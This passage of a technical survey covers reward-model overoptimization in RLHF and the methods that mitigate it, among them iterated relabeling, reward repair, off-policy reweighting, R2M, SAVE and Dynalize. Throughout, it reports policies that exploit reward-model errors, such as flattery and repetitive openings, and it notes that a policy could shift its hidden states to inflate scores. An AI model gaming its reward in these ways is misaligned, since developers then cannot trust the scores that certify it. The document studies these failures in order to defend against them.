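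For linear rewards with known features, the theorem rules this out too. If the confidence set contains the true weights, $\hat J$ is an underestimate for every possible policy at once, so the actor can't find a policy that the method overrates, however much it searches. The practical versions have no such guarantee. Coste and colleagues saw overoptimization with PPO, which shows that actors can find policies that an ensemble overrates.

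Developers can, however, update some uncertainty estimates without new human labels. For example, the chi-squared penalty and the max-min method both estimate divergence with a network that keeps learning throughout training. *Robust Optimization* found that the original implementation didn't update this network enough, so policies still visited situations the base policy never visited. In the traffic simulator, more updates roughly halved the time spent in such situations, but the true reward also fell, from −666 to −799. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network flagged no unfamiliar situations under any method, perhaps because it couldn't detect rare ones.

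### When the labels themselves are wrong

Suppose labelers consistently rate flattering answers 1 point too high. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons makes the confidence set ten times narrower, but it is still centered on the wrong value. Ensemble members will give similar wrong scores, and flattering answers will resemble the critic's training data if the base policy often gives them. Pessimism then barely reduces the error. The thumbs-up ratings behind the flattering ChatGPT update may have had this kind of bias.

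Zhu and colleagues' theorem avoids this case only by assuming that labelers choose according to the true reward, with random noise. If they don't, the guarantee applies to whatever reward their choices reflect.

The max-min method makes no assumption about where the proxy's errors come from, so in principle it covers biased labels as well. But $\rho$ then has to be the proxy's correlation with what the designers really want. They can't estimate this correlation from the biased comparisons, so they would need a smaller set of more trustworthy judgments on the base policy's responses.

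## Retraining the critic as the policy moves

A frozen reward model violates two conditions of actor-critic theory, that the critic learns from the current policy's outputs and that it keeps learning. Retraining the reward model during the run seems to satisfy both, and the two-timescale conditions suggest how fast it should learn.

Developers can retrain the reward model on new judgments of the policy's latest outputs, or they can adapt it to those outputs without collecting new judgments. New judgments can reveal that a high score was wrong. Without them, any improvement has to come from information already in the old labels or the models.

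### Four rounds of new labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labeling preferences, fitting the reward model and training the policy four times. They used AlpacaFarm, a test bed for preference training with instructions and simulated annotators. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators.

In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from these labels. PPO then trained the policy on that reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly every setup used eight random seeds.

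Repeating the cycle requires three decisions:

| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, an equal sample from every round, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Which reward to optimize | The latest reward model, a combination of all rounds' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
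| Where the policy restarts | The original fine-tuned model, the previous round's policy, or a blend | The original model was the most robust |

Overoptimization decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every setup.

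More data can't be the only reason for the improvement, because a reward model trained on just the latest round's 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also prevented the collapse. Comparisons from an optimized policy are evidently more useful than the same number from the original one. Keeping the old comparisons as well worked better still, perhaps because a restarted policy has to pass again through behavior seen in earlier rounds, where the reward models that McKinney and colleagues tested often failed.

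The choice of restart mattered most when a round had gone badly. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, using the same method of combining data, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Less variety could also make new labels less useful, just as an estimator in a control loop learns little without persistent excitation. Blended policies improved on average, but the most damaged runs didn't recover.

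A better critic may not help if the policy has already collapsed. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but discards what the old policy had learned.

### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and collect preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy. They then refit $g$ to all the preferences collected so far.

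Many corrections would fit the same preferences, so the method favors small ones. If the original reward ranked two runs correctly, a penalty keeps $g$ close to zero on both. If it ranked them wrongly, the penalty applies only to the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the overrated run. These penalties weaken in later rounds.

The team tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments that Laidlaw and colleagues also used, simulating preferences from the true reward. With three seeds per method, it matched or beat every alternative by the end, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

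The repaired rewards also reliably trained new policies from different random seeds, which many of McKinney and colleagues' reward models had failed to do. Training policies for longer than during the repair process gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but performance eventually deteriorated in glucose control.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain why longer training can be a problem. It guarantees that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes that labelers prefer whichever run loses less value through mistakes. The argument is as follows:

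1. A policy that is optimal under the repaired reward makes no mistakes by that reward's standard, so none of its runs can lose a comparison with the reference policy.
2. The repaired reward agrees with every label collected, including the comparisons between these two policies.
3. The labelers therefore never preferred a reference run either, so the reference policy can't be better.

The proof assumes noiseless labels on every pair of runs, which the experiments didn't have. It also assumes the policy has finished optimizing the repaired reward. If further training still changes the policy's behavior, it hasn't finished, and its new behavior may include runs that nobody has compared.

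### When repeated retraining settles down

Retraining creates a feedback loop, because each reward model determines which responses the next one learns from. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues analyzed such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

Their convergence condition depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\epsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The smoothness $L$ limits how much the gradient of the fitting loss changes when the data move by one unit. The number $m$ is the least curvature of that loss. Now suppose two reward models differ by a distance $D$:

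1. The responses they lead to differ by at most $\epsilon D$.
2. The gradients of the fitting loss on those responses differ by at most $L\epsilon D$.
3. Since the loss has curvature of at least $m$, the refitted reward models differ by at most $(L\epsilon/m)D$.

If

$$\epsilon<\frac{m}{L},$$

each round shrinks the difference by a constant factor, so retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

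Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. A KL penalty, especially one with a large $\beta$, helps by limiting how far the policy moves. Neural networks also lack the curvature that the theorem requires, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a real reward model.

The dial example, which has an actor with one parameter and a critic with one slope, shows both outcomes. In each round, the critic learns from exact true rewards on the latest policy's responses, and the actor then fully optimizes the critic under a KL penalty. The table gives the actor's true reward after each round. The penalty measures divergence from the base policy in the first two columns and from the previous round's policy in the third.

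| Round | $\beta=1$, base policy | $\beta=0.5$, base policy | $\beta=1$, previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Long run | 0.47 | alternates between 0.47 and 0.11 | 0.54 |

Near the stable point with $\beta=1$, each round of retraining roughly halves any deviation in the critic's slope and reverses its sign. With $\beta=0.5$, each round makes the deviation about 1.3 times as large, so retraining never settles, and every other policy is worse than the base policy, which scores 0.37.

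The first column also shows that a stable point need not be the best one. It earns 0.47, but the first critic, if left frozen, would have kept the actor at 0.50. When the penalty refers to the previous policy, the actor can continue until the critic's slope reaches zero, which gives the highest true reward the dial allows. (This last procedure is outside the theorem, because its data depend on earlier critics too.)

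A performatively optimal reward model has the smallest prediction error on the data it gives rise to, but it doesn't necessarily lead to the best policy. If a critic scores "plain" at 0, "good" at −1 and "odd" at −2, an unrestricted actor always answers "plain". The critic is then exactly right about every response the actor gives, but the true reward is 0.

Leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, avoid treating the other learner as fixed. The leader chooses its update knowing how the follower will respond. Liyuan Zheng, Tanner Fiez and colleagues applied this idea to actor-critic learning in 2021. If the actor leads and the critic's best response to it is $\phi^*(\theta)$, the actor follows

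$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\phi^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}.$$

The second term accounts for how the critic changes in response to the actor. This can make learning more stable when the critic is a value function, but with a reward model it would reward the actor for shifting the critic's future scores upward, which is undesirable. It makes more sense to let the reward model lead, since its designer could then choose it based on the policy it would eventually produce. But the designer would need to measure that policy's true reward.

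### Reweighting the old labels

Collecting new labels every round is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the original labels and gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

The usual way of fitting a reward model becomes inconsistent after the first policy update, meaning that it no longer approaches the right answer as the data grow. Even with unlimited comparisons, it approaches the reward model that best matches people's judgments of the base policy's outputs, and another model may better match their judgments of the current policy's outputs. This argument assumes that the reward model can't represent people's judgments exactly. If it could, the same model would be best for every policy.

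To correct the mismatch, they multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

In the dial example, at a setting of 10, "odd" is 18 times as likely as under the base policy and "good" is 1.8 times as likely, so a comparison between them gets a weight of 33. With unlimited data, reweighting gives a slope of −1.36, the same as new labels would. But if "odd" never appears in a small sample, reweighting can't correct its score.

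The error bound for this method grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be enormous for long texts. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 10 and raise it to the power 0.001. By their formula, no comparison can then count for more than 1.003 times its original weight, and one that has become $10^{43}$ times less likely still keeps about 90% of its weight. The practical method therefore changes the weights much less than the theory calls for, and the proof of consistency no longer covers it.

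Reweighting the data and retraining the critic still produced better policies. The team trained several language models to summarize Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model provided the labels and the final evaluation. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, PPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time on average over three seeds. Two rounds of reweighting and retraining raised this to 73.6%. On a chatbot task, the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

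Much of the improvement seems to come from another part of the method, moving the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each stage. In one experiment with a single run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the moving reference and the original reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of that gain. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

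Retraining the reward model more often gave worse results. One possible reason is that PPO's value function starts over each time the reward model changes and is inaccurate at first, so it has trouble keeping up with the reward model.

### When the reward model labels its own data

Other methods use new responses from the current policy but label them with the reward model, which can reinforce the reward model's errors. In the three-response example, once the average proxy score has risen to 2, "odd" is labeled better than average because it scores 4, and "good" is labeled worse because it scores 1. An update that treats these labels as correct raises the score of "odd" and lowers the score of "good".

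R2M, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also gives the reward model information from inside the policy. As the policy processes a response, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called hidden states. A small added network combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text before scoring it. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to rank the first above the second. An extra term spreads the scores out. Most of the reward model stays frozen, so the method takes little compute.

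With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, from 28.4% to 34.5%. With another model, it raised the win rate on summarization from 75.3% to 81.6%. When the team replaced the hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 25.4%. A version that updated the reward model's output layer without hidden states reached 31.0% on AlpacaEval but only 66.9% on summarization, well below the frozen reward model.

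The reward model also became more accurate on held-out comparisons, rising from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment. This suggests that the policy's hidden states contain useful information about quality. However, the test pairs came from a standard dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model scored the policy's own outputs late in training. The method could also create a new weakness, because the score now depends on the policy's hidden states as well as its text. Training could in principle change those states to earn a higher score for the same answer.

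*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, which gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score for each prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this prediction as positive examples and those that score below it as negative ones. It ignores responses too close to the average, especially early in training, and then pushes the two groups' scores further apart.

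With the stronger of two policies, SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy across six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Continuing to train on old preference data gave 76.4%, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave 76.1%. A new policy trained on SAVE's finished reward model had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 54.2%, compared with 51.7% using the original reward model and 53.3% for the policy trained alongside SAVE. R2M reached 52.0% in the same tests, a much smaller gain than in its own paper.

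The paper describes SAVE as a leader-follower game in which the policy searches for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and the reward model learns to make fewer of these mistakes. The policy may well find such responses, but the labels still come from the reward model. A lower loss means that the model's scores agree better with its own earlier labels, which could all be wrong in the same way. The small benchmark gains are evidence that the labels were right often enough to help in this experiment.

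### Writing new penalties during training

Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues tested on counseling and creative writing, leaves the reward model frozen and changes what surrounds it. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores and the penalties already in force. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and can add one penalty, written in plain language. A smaller language model then checks every response, and each penalty that applies costs half a point:

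$$r_t(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of penalties that apply to } y).$$

A penalty expires when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

| | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

These scores are from the outside benchmarks. The reward model's own scores were lower with Dynalize, as expected if part of the usual increase came from bad habits. Dynalize can only respond to what the policy already does, so it did not prevent those habits from appearing. For example, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it had without Dynalize until a penalty for that opening took effect.

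Dynalize adds two kinds of information that the reward model lacks: another model's assessment of which habits are bad, and a comparison of many responses, which reveals repetition that no single response would show. Dynalize therefore depends on the judgment of the model that writes the penalties. In counseling, that model also judged the benchmark. With a different judge, Dynalize's advantage at the end of training was slightly larger (4.06 against 3.54), so using one model for both roles probably doesn't explain it.

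The team also trained a new reward model using what Dynalize had found. They paired responses that triggered no penalties with responses that did, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples in the original training set. Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model still overoptimized, mostly through new behaviors.

### Does following the policy mean following the truth?

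*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. This happens in the "plain" example above, even with perfect labels. Biased labels are more dangerous because they can affect the responses the policy gives most often, and new labels with the same bias only confirm the wrong scores.

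Still, retraining the reward model as the policy moves is enough when labels are accurate and a response counts as a single action. In that case, a reward model that stays accurate on the current policy's responses gives the actor nearly the right direction, however wrong it is elsewhere. The improvement over Wolf and colleagues' four rounds fits this account. Baldo and colleagues' failed retraining doesn't contradict it, because they retrained once, without new human judgments, and then froze the reward model again.

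This argument covers each step of training, but it doesn't show that training ends at a good policy. An actor that follows accurate local directions can still settle on a mediocre policy, and labels on that policy's usual responses won't reveal a better one. To find it, developers have to use some of their labels on responses the current policy rarely gives. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this by comparing each new policy with a reference policy. In the "plain" example, one accurate comparison between "plain" and "good" would show that the critic ranked them in the wrong order.
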